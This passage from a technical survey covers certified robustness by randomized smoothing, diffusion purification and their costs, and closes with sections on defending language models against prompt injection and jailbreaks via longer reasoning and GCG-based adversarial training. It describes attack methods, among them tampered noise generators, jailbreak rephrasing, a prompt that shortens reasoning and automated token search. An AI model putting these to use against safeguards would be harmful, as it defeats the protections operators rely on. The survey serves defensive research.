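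On ImageNet, a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.5 only guarantees robustness to ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.33/255. The smallest change an 8-bit file can store is 1/255, so this ℓ∞ guarantee covers no change made by an attacker who submits ordinary image files. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.09. Even with σ = 1.00, certifying that radius would require about 12 billion noisy copies of the image, all classified the same way.

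Converting to ℓ1 loses nothing, because the ℓ2 size of a change is never larger than its ℓ1 size. Cullen and colleagues give the general rule. A certificate of radius r_p in the ℓp norm guarantees a radius in the ℓq norm of

$$r_q = \min\!\left(d^{\,1/q-1/p},\,1\right) r_p$$

### Why large images are harder to certify

Another kind of noise might suit ℓ∞ attackers better. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, proved that a large family of alternatives can't help much. They assume that the operator draws the noise independently for each value from the same continuous, symmetric distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the certificate uses only the probabilities of the top two classes, p₁ and p₂. If p₁ is at least one half, the largest radius that anyone can certify in the ℓp norm is at most

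$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2}\;d^{\,1/2-1/p}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_2}}\right)$$

For p above 2, this limit shrinks as the image grows. For ℓ∞ it shrinks as 1/√d.

The proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the noisy values. Independent noise mostly cancels in that sum, which has a standard deviation of σ√d. An attacker who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, so an ε of around σ/√d is enough to change the vote. FGSM exploits the same effect, since small changes add up when they all move the output in the same direction.

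If σ = 0.25 and the leading class has 99% of the votes, with the rest going to one other class, Gaussian noise certifies an ℓ∞ change of 2.7 levels on CIFAR-10, and no noise in this family can certify more than 8.1. On ImageNet the figures are 0.38 and 1.2 levels. Kumar and colleagues derive tighter limits for two kinds of uniform noise, and these limits shrink even faster as images get larger. They also found on CIFAR-10 that, at a fixed σ, the shape of the noise hardly affected the base classifier's accuracy, so other shapes don't make up for a weaker guarantee by being more accurate. They note that Blum and colleagues independently described the difficulty with ℓ∞ attacks in the same year.

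An operator can avoid the shrinkage by increasing the noise σ in proportion to √d, which keeps the ℓ∞ radius constant. Larger images tolerate more noise when their extra pixels mostly repeat their neighbours, but this stops working when the classes differ in fine detail. Pixel values also stay between 0 and 1 however large the image is, so the growing noise eventually hides the picture.

For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the known limit on the certified ℓ2 radius does not shrink as images get larger. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites this limit, which Wu and colleagues proved in 2021 for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. The limit contains a factor of 5/√d, which falls as the image grows, but this is multiplied by roughly the ℓ2 size of the noise. For Gaussian noise that size is about σ√d, so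 the √d cancels and the limit stays near 5σ for images of any size. The limit shrinks only if the operator keeps the total amount of noise fixed as the image grows.

Using more information than the top two probabilities may also keep the certified ℓ∞ radius from shrinking as the input dimension d grows. Double-sampling smoothing also measures the votes under a second noise distribution, which requires a second set of noisy copies. According to *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023), it can certify an ℓ2 radius that grows with √d, which would keep the equivalent ℓ∞ radius constant.

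### Large changes that people overlook

An attacker who ignores the ℓ2 limit can obtain a certificate for a wrong answer. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein demonstrated this in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) with the Shadow Attack, a version of PGD with no cap on the size of the change. Instead, it penalises changes that alter the average colour, vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, or affect red, green and blue differently. The result looks like a soft change in light and shade, although its ℓ2 size is large.

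To obtain a large certificate, the attack minimises the loss for a wrong class, averaged over 400 noisy copies of the image. It takes 300 steps for each wrong class and keeps the best result. On CIFAR-10 this takes about 2.2 million F per image, the same as computing 22 certificates, although Ghiasi and colleagues found that ten steps were usually enough. The less restricted of the attack's two versions succeeded on every image for which the classifier had given an answer. The table compares the average certified radii of natural and attacked images.

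| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues say that attacked images receive larger radii on average than natural ones, but this isn't true of ImageNet at the two higher noise levels. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes there, so a full search might find larger radii. On CIFAR-10, treating a small radius as a warning sign would flag natural images more often than attacked ones. At σ = 0.50, rejecting every image with a radius below 0.47 would reject roughly half of the natural images and probably only about a tenth of the attacked ones.

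These certificates are valid but misleading, because they guarantee only that the answer is stable, even if it is wrong. Ordinary errors can also receive certificates whenever a wrong label wins a clear majority of the votes.

Ordinary geometric changes are also far outside any achievable radius. Take a 32 by 32 picture that is black on the left and white on the right. Shifting it by one pixel changes a column of 32 pixels from one extreme to the other. Across three colour channels, that changes 96 values and has an ℓ2 size of 9.8. The largest possible radius with σ = 1.00 and 100,000 copies is 3.81. Rotations move edges in the same way. A change to a patch of five by five pixels, about 2% of the picture, can have an ℓ2 size of up to 8.7.

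### Attacks on the source of the noise

The guarantee also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that the attacker can't predict it. Programs usually produce noise with a pseudo-random number generator, which calculates its whole sequence from a starting value called the seed. If the operator uses the same seed for every query and the attacker learns it, the attacker can search for an image that misleads the model on the noisy copies that seed produces. This is most dangerous when the operator predicts from only 100 copies. Using a new, secret seed for each query prevents this attack.

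Dahiya and colleagues studied an attacker who tampers with the random number generator. They modified the default generator in NumPy, a common numerical library, and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. Their most effective change altered only the bit that sets the sign in each 64-bit number, which made all the noise positive. Among images whose predicted class stayed the same, 28% received a certified radius at least 1.5 times too large, and the largest overstatement was 81-fold.

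That maximum is less serious than it sounds, because the image's radius was tiny to begin with. With 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25, no radius can exceed 0.80, so the image's radius with unaltered noise was less than 0.01. Replacing the Gaussian noise directly with all-positive noise also reduced the number of correct answers from 374 to 314 out of 500. An operator who regularly checks accuracy on labelled images would see that drop, although Dahiya and colleagues describe the attack as hard to notice from the classifier's accuracy. A subtler version, which flipped only some of the signs, still overstated the radius by at least half for 9% of images.

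Standard tests of randomness can miss these attacks when run on too little data. Dahiya and colleagues used the test suite of NIST, the US standards institute. Three of its tests detected every modified generator when given a million bits at a time, but they were much worse at detecting the subtler ones below about 100,000 bits. NIST's recommended minimum for those three tests is 100 bits. A separate test for Gaussian shape, run on 5,000 samples, missed one of the modified generators.

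One CIFAR-10 certificate from 100,100 copies uses more than 300 million noise values, which gives an operator plenty of data for a better check. Computing the mean, spread and shape of these values takes little work compared with running the network and would reveal even a small distortion. The check should use the same values that go into the certificate, because a compromised generator could produce good noise during separate tests. It also has to run on a machine the attacker doesn't control. Dahiya and colleagues point out that a dishonest cloud service could remove the customer's noise with a denoiser and add its own.

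### When the attacker wants no answer

In most threat models, an attacker succeeds only by causing a wrong answer. Dahiya and colleagues give the example of an analyst who uses a smoothed classifier to find tanks in satellite images. An attacker who makes the classifier abstain may hide a tank just as well as one who gets it labelled as a truck.

An attacker can cause abstentions by tampering with the noise or by altering the image. Even a change within the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and larger changes make this easier. The damage depends on how the operator handles abstentions. If a filter lets through everything it can't classify, the attacker's image gets through. Sending those cases to a person is safer but lets the attacker flood the reviewers.

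Repeating the vote with more noisy copies when the program can't decide also lets an attacker use up its computation by sending borderline pictures. If the program predicts from 100 copies and then moves to 100,000, each borderline picture takes about a thousand times as much computation. Cohen and colleagues measured 110 seconds per ImageNet certificate, and at that rate 33 such pictures an hour would keep a graphics card fully occupied. A threat model for a smoothed classifier should therefore state whether abstention harms the operator. If it does, tests under attack should count abstentions as errors.

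### Noise for other kinds of change

A possible remedy for these mismatches, based on Rosenfeld and colleagues' general view, is to randomise whatever the attacker can change. The table lists several options. The standard for sampled methods is 100,100 runs per certificate.

| Attack | What the operator randomises | Model runs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 changes | every value, with uniform noise | 100,100 | weak against ℓ∞ in large images |
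| ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes | every value, once with each noise | 200,200 | abstains if the two votes disagree |
| A few altered values | which values the model sees | 100,100 | model sees little of the input |
| Rotation | the angle | 100,100 | pixel rounding breaks the exact proof |
| Patch | nothing; the model sees each strip in turn | 32 in the example below | model must classify from a strip |
| Flipped training labels | the training labels | 100,100 trained models, or no sampling with a linear model | practical only for simple models |

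Uniform noise works well against ℓ1 attackers because changing one input value by r moves only a fraction r/(2b) of the noise cube outside its original position, where b is the largest noise value. The certified ℓ1 radius is therefore 2b(p_A − ½), where p_A is the winning class's share of the votes. With σ = 0.25 for both kinds of noise, a class with 80% of the votes gets an ℓ1 radius of 0.26 from uniform noise and 0.21 from Gaussian noise. With 99% of the votes, Gaussian noise gives the larger radius, 0.58 compared with 0.42.

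Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, run both certifications, which takes twice the computation of one, and combine the results. If both votes give the same class, their method reports the larger radius for each norm. If one vote abstains, the method uses the other, and if the two give different classes, the method abstains. On CIFAR-10, adding uniform noise gave a small gain. It raised the average certified radius in ℓ1 from 0.742 to 0.783 and clean accuracy from 59.30% to 60.26%, and left the average ℓ2 radius at 0.742.

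The combined certificate is also weaker than it looks, because the larger radius guarantees only the vote it came from. Near the edge of that radius, this vote may be so close that it abstains, while the other vote returns a different class with high confidence. The combined classifier would then return that different class, despite the certificate. Reporting the smaller radius when the votes agree would ensure that both votes' leading classes stay fixed within it, but would lose most of the gain.

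To defend against attackers who replace a few values or words, the operator can delete random parts of each copy of the input. Suppose each copy loses 90% of its elements and the attacker has replaced three. All three are missing from 0.9³, or 73%, of the copies, so the attack can change at most 27% of the votes, and a class with more than 77% keeps its majority. However, the model has to recognise the input from a tenth of its elements, which is difficult. Cullen and colleagues mention related certificates from 2023 for sequences, which limit the number of edits instead of an ℓp norm. For inputs whose values come from a fixed list, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a method by Lee and colleagues that switches values at random instead of deleting them.

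Smoothing against rotations randomises only the angle, so the size of the image doesn't matter. If the angles have a standard deviation of ten degrees and the classifier gives 90% of the rotated copies the same label, the usual formula gives a certified rotation of 12.8 degrees. Rotating a grid of pixels twice doesn't give quite the same picture as rotating it once by the total angle, so the proof has to allow for the difference. The certificate doesn't cover pixel noise added to the rotated picture.

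*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) mentions derandomised smoothing for patches, which averages over parts of the image instead of over noise. For example, a model might classify a CIFAR-10 image from a vertical strip four pixels wide, once for each of the 32 possible positions, with strips wrapping around the edge. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight strips, and each changed vote reduces the leading class's margin by at most two, so no such patch can change the prediction if that margin is more than 16 votes. This takes 32 forward passes and has no sampling error, but the model has to identify objects from narrow strips.

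Rosenfeld and colleagues applied the same idea to attackers who change training labels. A direct version would train a new model for every random set of labels, which is infeasible for deep networks. Instead, they train only a linear classifier, whose vote they can bound by calculation, on features from an existing network. If they flip each label with 40% probability, a prediction with 99% of the vote would tolerate 19 changed labels. On a task of telling dogs from fish, they report 81.3% certified accuracy against an attacker who could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%.

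### A mismatch in intrusion detection

In Li's study, the certificate and the limit on the attacker use different norms. Two language models, each with eight billion parameters, read descriptions of network connections and label them as normal or as a type of attack. The attacker may change each feature under their direct control by up to ε, which is an ℓ∞ limit, while the certificate is in ℓ2.

Li adds noise only to the features that the attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes and port numbers. Each dataset has 14 to 27 of these features, so converting between norms multiplies the required radius by about four or five, compared with 55 on CIFAR-10. Covering the smallest attack budget, ε = 0.05, requires an ℓ2 radius of 0.19 to 0.26. The table compares certified accuracy at that radius with certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.05, which is easy to confuse with the budget. On RT-IoT2022,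 Li trained the models with twice as many noisy copies of each example as on the other two datasets.

| Dataset | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B, at 0.05 | LLaMA3-8B, at radius needed | Qwen3-8B, at 0.05 | Qwen3-8B, at radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 0.187 | 76.2% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.250 | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 0.260 | 75.6% | 65.5% | 69.0% | 64.9% |

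Li acknowledges the gap and warns against reading the method as a full ℓ∞ certificate. The threat model also includes larger budgets of 0.15 and 0.30. A budget of 0.15 requires a radius of at least 0.56, but with σ = 0.25 and the 200 copies that Li used, no radius can exceed 0.46, so the method certifies nothing against either budget. Increasing σ to 1.00 raises the maximum radius to 1.83, which is enough for both budgets in principle.

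What the certificate covers depends as much on the choice of features as on the norm. The certificate assumes that all other features stay fixed, including flow rates and some timing statistics that Li classes as indirectly controllable. An attacker who sends more or larger packets will usually change those too, and the certificate doesn't cover such a change, however small.

The main comparison also overstates the benefit of restricting the noise. For LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, certified accuracy at radius 0.05 was 76% with restricted noise and 4% with noise on every feature, but the model had been trained only with restricted noise. A model trained with noise on every feature reached 57%. On HIKARI-2021, that training gave LLaMA3-8B 99%, with a certificate that covers changes to all features. The restricted method reached 82%. The test sets have only 120 to 168 connections, so a figure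 such as 69.4% is uncertain by about seven points either way.

### Does certification make a system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may harm it. Clean and attacked inputs can both receive a certificate, so having one doesn't show that an input is clean. Each certificate covers a single norm, and an attacker can use another. Certified radii are often so small that imperceptible attacks remain possible outside them. Publishing the radius also helps attackers, who can skip the region where no adversarial example exists. Their main worry is that people will hear "guarantee" and neglect other precautions.

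A smoothing certificate doesn't detect altered inputs, but if the attacker stays within the certified norm and radius, the alteration can't change the label. The operator therefore doesn't need to know whether an input is clean, because the unaltered original would have received the same label. If that label is wrong, the classifier would have made the same mistake on the original, so the attacker gained nothing by altering the picture.

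Publishing the radii is less of a concern under the white-box assumption, because an attacker who has the model can calculate them. It is a concern when outsiders can only send queries, and an operator can then keep the radii private.

However, this answer works only if something limits the attacker to the certified set. For most image classifiers nothing does, since a person who can submit a slightly altered file can also submit a rotated one or run the Shadow Attack. Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate alone gives little information about how secure such a system is. They consider the objection that partial protection is still an improvement, and reply that it may make people complacent. They support this prediction with a comparison to privacy guarantees, not with evidence from certified systems. They also ask developers to present a certificate as a limited assurance, tied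 to a stated threat model, perturbation budget and kind of data, which is reasonable whether or not certificates cause complacency.

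## Choosing between the defences by total cost

Adversarial training adds most of its computation before a model goes into use, and randomised smoothing adds most of it afterwards. Which takes less in total depends on how many queries the model will answer. If training takes T, each query takes q and the model answers Q queries, the total is

$$C = T + qQ$$

Writing A for adversarial training and S for smoothing, the two totals are equal at

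$$Q^{*} = \frac{T_A - T_S}{q_S - q_A}$$

Smoothing takes less computation below Q\* queries, and adversarial training takes less above it.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, which makes 5 million training examples, counting repeats. Noise training for smoothing takes 3F per example, or 15 million F in total. Adversarial training using TRADES with ten attack steps takes 27F per example, or 135 million F in total, which is 120 million F more than noise training.

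The adversarially trained model then answers each query with one forward pass. Smoothing with 100 noisy copies takes 99F more per query, which adds up to 120 million F after about 1.2 million queries. With 100,000 copies, the extra computation reaches that total after about 1,200 queries. A service that answers one query a second reaches 1.2 million queries in two weeks, and one that answers a thousand a second reaches it in 20 minutes.

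This example assumes that both defences use the same network and training schedule. The table shows how far the break-even point moves when they don't.

| Change to the example | Extra training, adversarial | Extra per query, smoothing | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 million F | 99F | 1.2 million queries |
| 100,000 copies instead of 100 | 120 million F | 99,999F | 1,200 |
| Plain adversarial training (23F) instead of TRADES | 100 million F | 99F | 1.0 million |
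| Adversarially trained network 7.4 times as large | 984 million F | 92.6F | 10.6 million |
| Adversarial training on 500 million examples | 13.5 billion F | 99F | 136 million |
| SmoothAdv at 184F per example | none (785 million F less) | 99F | smoothing always takes more |

The fifth row uses the number of images used to train the record CIFAR-10 model, so a developer who wants the best robust accuracy should expect a break-even point far above 1.2 million. At its most compute-intensive setting, SmoothAdv takes more computation to train than ordinary adversarial training, and it still needs the noisy copies to answer each query.

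Testing can also take more compute than training. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes a billion F, over seven times as much as the whole adversarial training run. Certifying 500 takes 50 million F, which is close to the minimum for running AutoAttack on 10,000 images, 44 million F if half of them withstand the attack.

Comparing these costs only makes sense if the developer would accept either measured accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks or a certified ℓ2 radius.

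### Latency, devices and abstentions

The noisy copies don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can process many at once. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* gives 0.062 seconds for one pass of an ImageNet picture through a ResNet-50, and Cohen and colleagues took 0.15 seconds for 100 noisy copies. The timings come from different cards and programs, but they suggest that 100 times the computation can take only two or three times as long. Processing 100,000 copies took 110 seconds on one card and would take about one second on a hundred cards.

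Parallel sampling shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. With smoothing at 0.15 seconds per picture, a service that peaks at 1,000 queries a second needs about 150 cards. At the same speed per pass, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 needs one or two. The developer can schedule training for when machines are cheap, whereas the operator needs enough cards for the busiest hour.

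A phone or a camera can process only a few copies at once, so the wait and the energy use both rise roughly in proportion to the number of copies. Total queries also grow with the number of devices. If 100,000 cameras each classify ten pictures a day, together they pass 1.2 million queries on the second day.

The formula leaves out the computation or human work needed to handle abstentions. On ImageNet at σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of predictions when it used 100 copies. Repeating those votes with 10,000 copies adds an average of 1,200F per query, twelve times the computation of the original vote, and would lower the break-even point in the example to about 92,000 queries. If people review the abstentions instead, they would have 120,000 pictures to check for every million queries, which would take 2,000 hours at one minute each.

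### How retraining moves the break-even point

Each retraining takes 120 million F more with adversarial training than with smoothing, so one retraining moves the break-even point from 1.2 million queries to 2.4 million. If the service has answered 1.5 million queries by then, adversarial training goes from about 29 million F ahead to about 91 million F behind. For a model that needs regular retraining, the break-even point is 1.2 million queries between one retraining and the next.

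New training data or a new architecture means retraining under either defence, but a change in the threat model may affect only one of them. If attackers start using a larger ℓ2 budget, the operator of a smoothed classifier may only need to increase the number of noisy copies, which raises the certified radius up to a limit set by σ. Raising σ means retraining the base classifier at 3F per example, unless a diffusion denoiser that works at many noise levels sits in front of it. An adversarially trained model needs further training on the new attacks. If only the adversarially trained model has to be fully retrained, the break-even point moves to about 2.6 million queries.

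Updating an existing robust model takes much less compute. Ten epochs at 27F take 13.5 million F, which moves the break-even point by at most 136,000 queries. Retraining also invalidates anything the operator prepared for the old model, such as the surrogate in RRISE. That surrogate breaks even with full sampling only after about as many queries as there are training images.

An operator can also answer most queries with an adversarially trained model and certify a few with a smoothed one. Certifying one query in a thousand adds about 100F to the average per query, as much as running a 100-copy vote on every query. The rule for choosing which queries to certify must not depend on anything the attacker can influence, such as the model's confidence.

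### Purifying inputs with a diffusion model

Smoothing is one of many ways to use extra computation at run time, and most of the others have a poor record. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) attacked nine defences that clean up each input or adjust the model to it. These defences took 2 to 518 times as long as ordinary inference. The slowest had a reported robust accuracy of 51.02% on CIFAR-10, which fell to 3.7% under their attacks. Four of the nine made an already robust model slightly less robust.

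Diffusion purification, the best-known current version, adds Gaussian noise to the input and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the attack. An ordinary classifier then labels the result. Unlike denoised smoothing, it normally uses a single noisy copy, without a vote or certificate. It requires neither retraining the classifier nor specifying an attack in advance.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced the standard method, DiffPure. On a V100 graphics card, DiffPure raised the time for one CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 to 10.56 seconds, about 190 times as long. The time for one ImageNet image rose from 0.062 to as much as 17.14 seconds. The denoising steps must run one after another, so extra cards don't shorten the wait for a single image. If computation grew in proportion to time, DiffPure would use up the 120 million F in the example after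 about 630,000 queries.

DiffPure reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, but a later evaluation found much lower accuracy. An attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of denoising steps, and computing them normally takes too much memory. The original test used a method that saves memory but gives inaccurate gradients. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a shorter chain that removes the same amount of noise. Under PGD with gradients averaged over many noise draws, accuracy was 74.38% with the old gradient method and 46.84% with the new one.

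In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) recomputed each denoising step to get exact gradients. They also changed how they counted success, because a single purification can succeed by luck and an attacker who can resubmit an image needs only one to fail. They argue on theoretical grounds that the attack steers the diffusion model, itself a neural network, into producing images that the classifier gets wrong.

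| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD with better gradients | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote of ten purifications | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues, all ten purifications must be right | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack, majority vote of 128 | 3.13% |

The first four rows use the 8/255 budget, but not all use the same classifier. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites an even lower figure, 16.8%, for an attacker who knows the random draws. The usual white-box threat model does not give the attacker that knowledge.

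The low-frequency attack in the last row spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels and limits them by LPIPS, the perceptual distance, instead of the norm bound. It also cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained network to 0.78%, so it gives no reason to prefer either defence. Against attacks within the norm bound, adversarial training is clearly better. The best adversarially trained network from 2024 reached 73.71% accuracy with one pass, while ten purifications run one after another reached 39.45% and would take over 100 seconds per image at DiffPure's original speed.

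Newer purifiers are faster. *NADD* (2026) reports 0.5 to 10.2 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, depending on the number of steps, and *DBLP* (2025) reports 0.2 seconds per sample. *LightPure* (2024) presents a purifier for mobile devices. DiffPure would be impractical on them because it needs about 7 GB of graphics memory for one ImageNet image, as measured in *DRIFT* (2025). But *LightPure* acknowledges that purification usually falls behind adversarial training under adaptive attacks. *TARO* (2026) reports much better resistance to the low-frequency attack than two standard purifiers, which both scored 0.0%, but that test used only 64 images.

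Small tests are common because attacking a purifier takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on 64 images took two A100 GPUs two days and left worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. An earlier attempt had used about 2,000 GPU hours. A high reported accuracy for a new purifier may therefore only mean that nobody has yet run a strong enough attack.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

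Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can let them write more. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether this helps OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini resist attacks. They did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied. They argue that longer reasoning, unlike adversarial training and smoothing, does not require the defender to know in advance how an attacker might change the input.

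In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked span of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or the correct answer times seven. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose first, because a model that reasons very little may fail to follow the attacker's pattern. Tests with instructions hidden in web pages gave similar results.

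Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest, and the three levels in between differed little from each other. The highest level therefore roughly doubled the attackers' work, which is useful but far from guaranteeing that attacks will fail.

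Longer reasoning did not help when the rule was unclear. An automated attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer plainly broke the policy, and it succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. The team also found a prompt that makes a model reason less, which removes the protection, but an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the idea on 12 open models. They set the length of reasoning by cutting it off or by adding the word "Wait" to prolong it. QwQ-32B resisted instructions planted in its input about 35% of the time with 100 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning, and about 75% of the time with 16,000. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed. Since each token takes a forward pass, the longer reasoning requires up to 160 times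 as much generation, more than the hundredfold increase from voting over 100 noisy copies.

The result reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning and succeeds whenever forbidden text appears in it. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to planted instructions then fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token has a chance p of containing such text, the chance over L tokens is 1 − (1 − p)^L. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. This matters more if the attacker wants a password, which does harm wherever it appears, than if the attacker wants the model to send an email, since the model can mention the email in its reasoning without sending it.

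### Why robust training makes extra reasoning more useful

Reasoning helped much less with altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 attacked images, the most reasoning that Zaremba and colleagues tried lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. The paper proposes that a model can reason its way to following an instruction only if it still understands the attacked input, and that it understands the input better if its training included similar ones. If so, extra computation should help adversarially trained models most.

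This was tested on three related models that answer questions about images. LLaVA had no adversarial training, FARE had a little, at 2/255, and Delta2 had a lot, at 8/255. The prompt stated the true shape, colour or texture of an object and told the model to trust the text over the picture. A white-box PGD attacker with a budget of 64/255 tried to force a chosen wrong answer. Repeating the statement was a crude way to add computation. With five copies of the statement instead of none, the average number of attack steps needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for LLaVA, from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2.

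The ranking fits the explanation, but most of Delta2's gain came from the first statement, which raised the average to 50.8 steps. The next four added 12.4 steps, but each average has a standard error of 8 to 10, so this is weak evidence that computation, rather than the instruction itself, made the difference. An attacker can also easily run 38 more gradient steps. At a budget of 16/255, FARE gained more, from 18.8 to 27.2, and no attack on Delta2 succeeded within 100 steps.

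The team also compared direct answers of up to five tokens with step-by-step answers of up to 500 on Attack-Bard.

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, step by step | Attacked, direct | Attacked, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, reasoning added 6.5 points for LLaVA and 9.5 for FARE. That difference is six pictures, so the table alone is not enough to prove the explanation. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained only 0.5 and 5 points, which suggests that size does not determine the gain. InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, gained significantly only after the team adversarially fine-tuned the part that processes images.

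Delta2 scored 24 points more than LLaVA on attacked pictures without any extra reasoning, although the models may differ in other ways. Using up to 100 times as many tokens per answer raised LLaVA's score by 6.5 points. However, robust training lowers accuracy on clean pictures, and McDonald and colleagues recommend it mainly for security uses.

### Four common cases

Comparing the defences by total cost is useful only after ruling out any that don't cover the likely attacker. If attackers can rotate pictures or move pixels, that may rule out both. Where small changes are the main concern, the following choices are a reasonable start. The figure for the denoiser assumes that one denoising step takes 4F.

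| Case | Defence to try first | Computation per query | Reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-volume service | Adversarial training | 1F | At ten million queries a day, 100-copy voting adds 990 million F daily, compared with 120 million F per training run | Accuracy on clean inputs and under attacks left out of training |
| Low-volume, high-stakes use | Smoothing with a certificate for every input | 100,100F | A hundred ImageNet pictures a day take one 2019 card about three hours, and each certified answer has a proof | Whether anything holds the attacker to the certified radius, and who handles abstentions |
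| Small device | Adversarial training of a small network | 1F | Training runs on other machines, and the device makes one pass | Robust accuracy of the small network in the form that runs on the device |
| Model that cannot be retrained | Denoiser and smoothing | 500F to predict, about 500,000F to certify | The operator needs only the model's answers | Accuracy on denoised inputs, and the price of each query if someone else runs the model |

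## Adversarial training and smoothing for language models

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its answer one token at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page that the model reads while working for someone else. Researchers have adapted adversarial training and smoothing to both kinds of attack, but they first had to choose a perturbation set.

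### Why the perturbation set is harder to state for text

For images, a norm bound limits the attacker to changes that mostly don't affect the correct label, and it gives PGD a continuous region to search. No measure of distance between texts does either of these things well.

Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient and has to swap whole tokens instead. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of positions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to fill ten positions. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) argue that searching so many combinations takes too much computation to do during training.

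The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of how much a prompt's meaning has changed. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, while translating the request replaces nearly every token and preserves its meaning. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate set containing all rephrasings of a prompt, but nobody can list the set's members or measure its size.

An attacker who can send several messages can read each answer before writing the next message, so no single message has to look harmful. The threat model must therefore cover strategies instead of altered inputs. The Go experiments had the same difficulty, even though every legal move in Go can be listed.

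Prompt injection allows a more precise threat model, because the defender can specify where the attacker may write. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) assume in *SecPO* that the attacker can add text to the parts of the input marked as untrusted but cannot change the user's request. This assumption clearly defines which attacks are allowed, but no training run could cover all the text an attacker might add.

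### Training on searched text

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on attacks found by an automated token search called greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Their method is called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). At each step, GCG uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on many of them and keeps the one that makes a chosen harmful answer most likely.

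One GCG attack on a model with seven billion parameters took 20 minutes on an A100 GPU. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 unfinished attacks, much as "free" adversarial training carries perturbations over from one batch to the next. Each training step takes eight attacks from the pool, improves them with five GCG steps and updates the model. Every 50 training steps, R2D2 restarts a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

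The full 500-step training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU hours. Searching for all 4,000 attacks from scratch would have taken about 1,330 GPU hours before any training.

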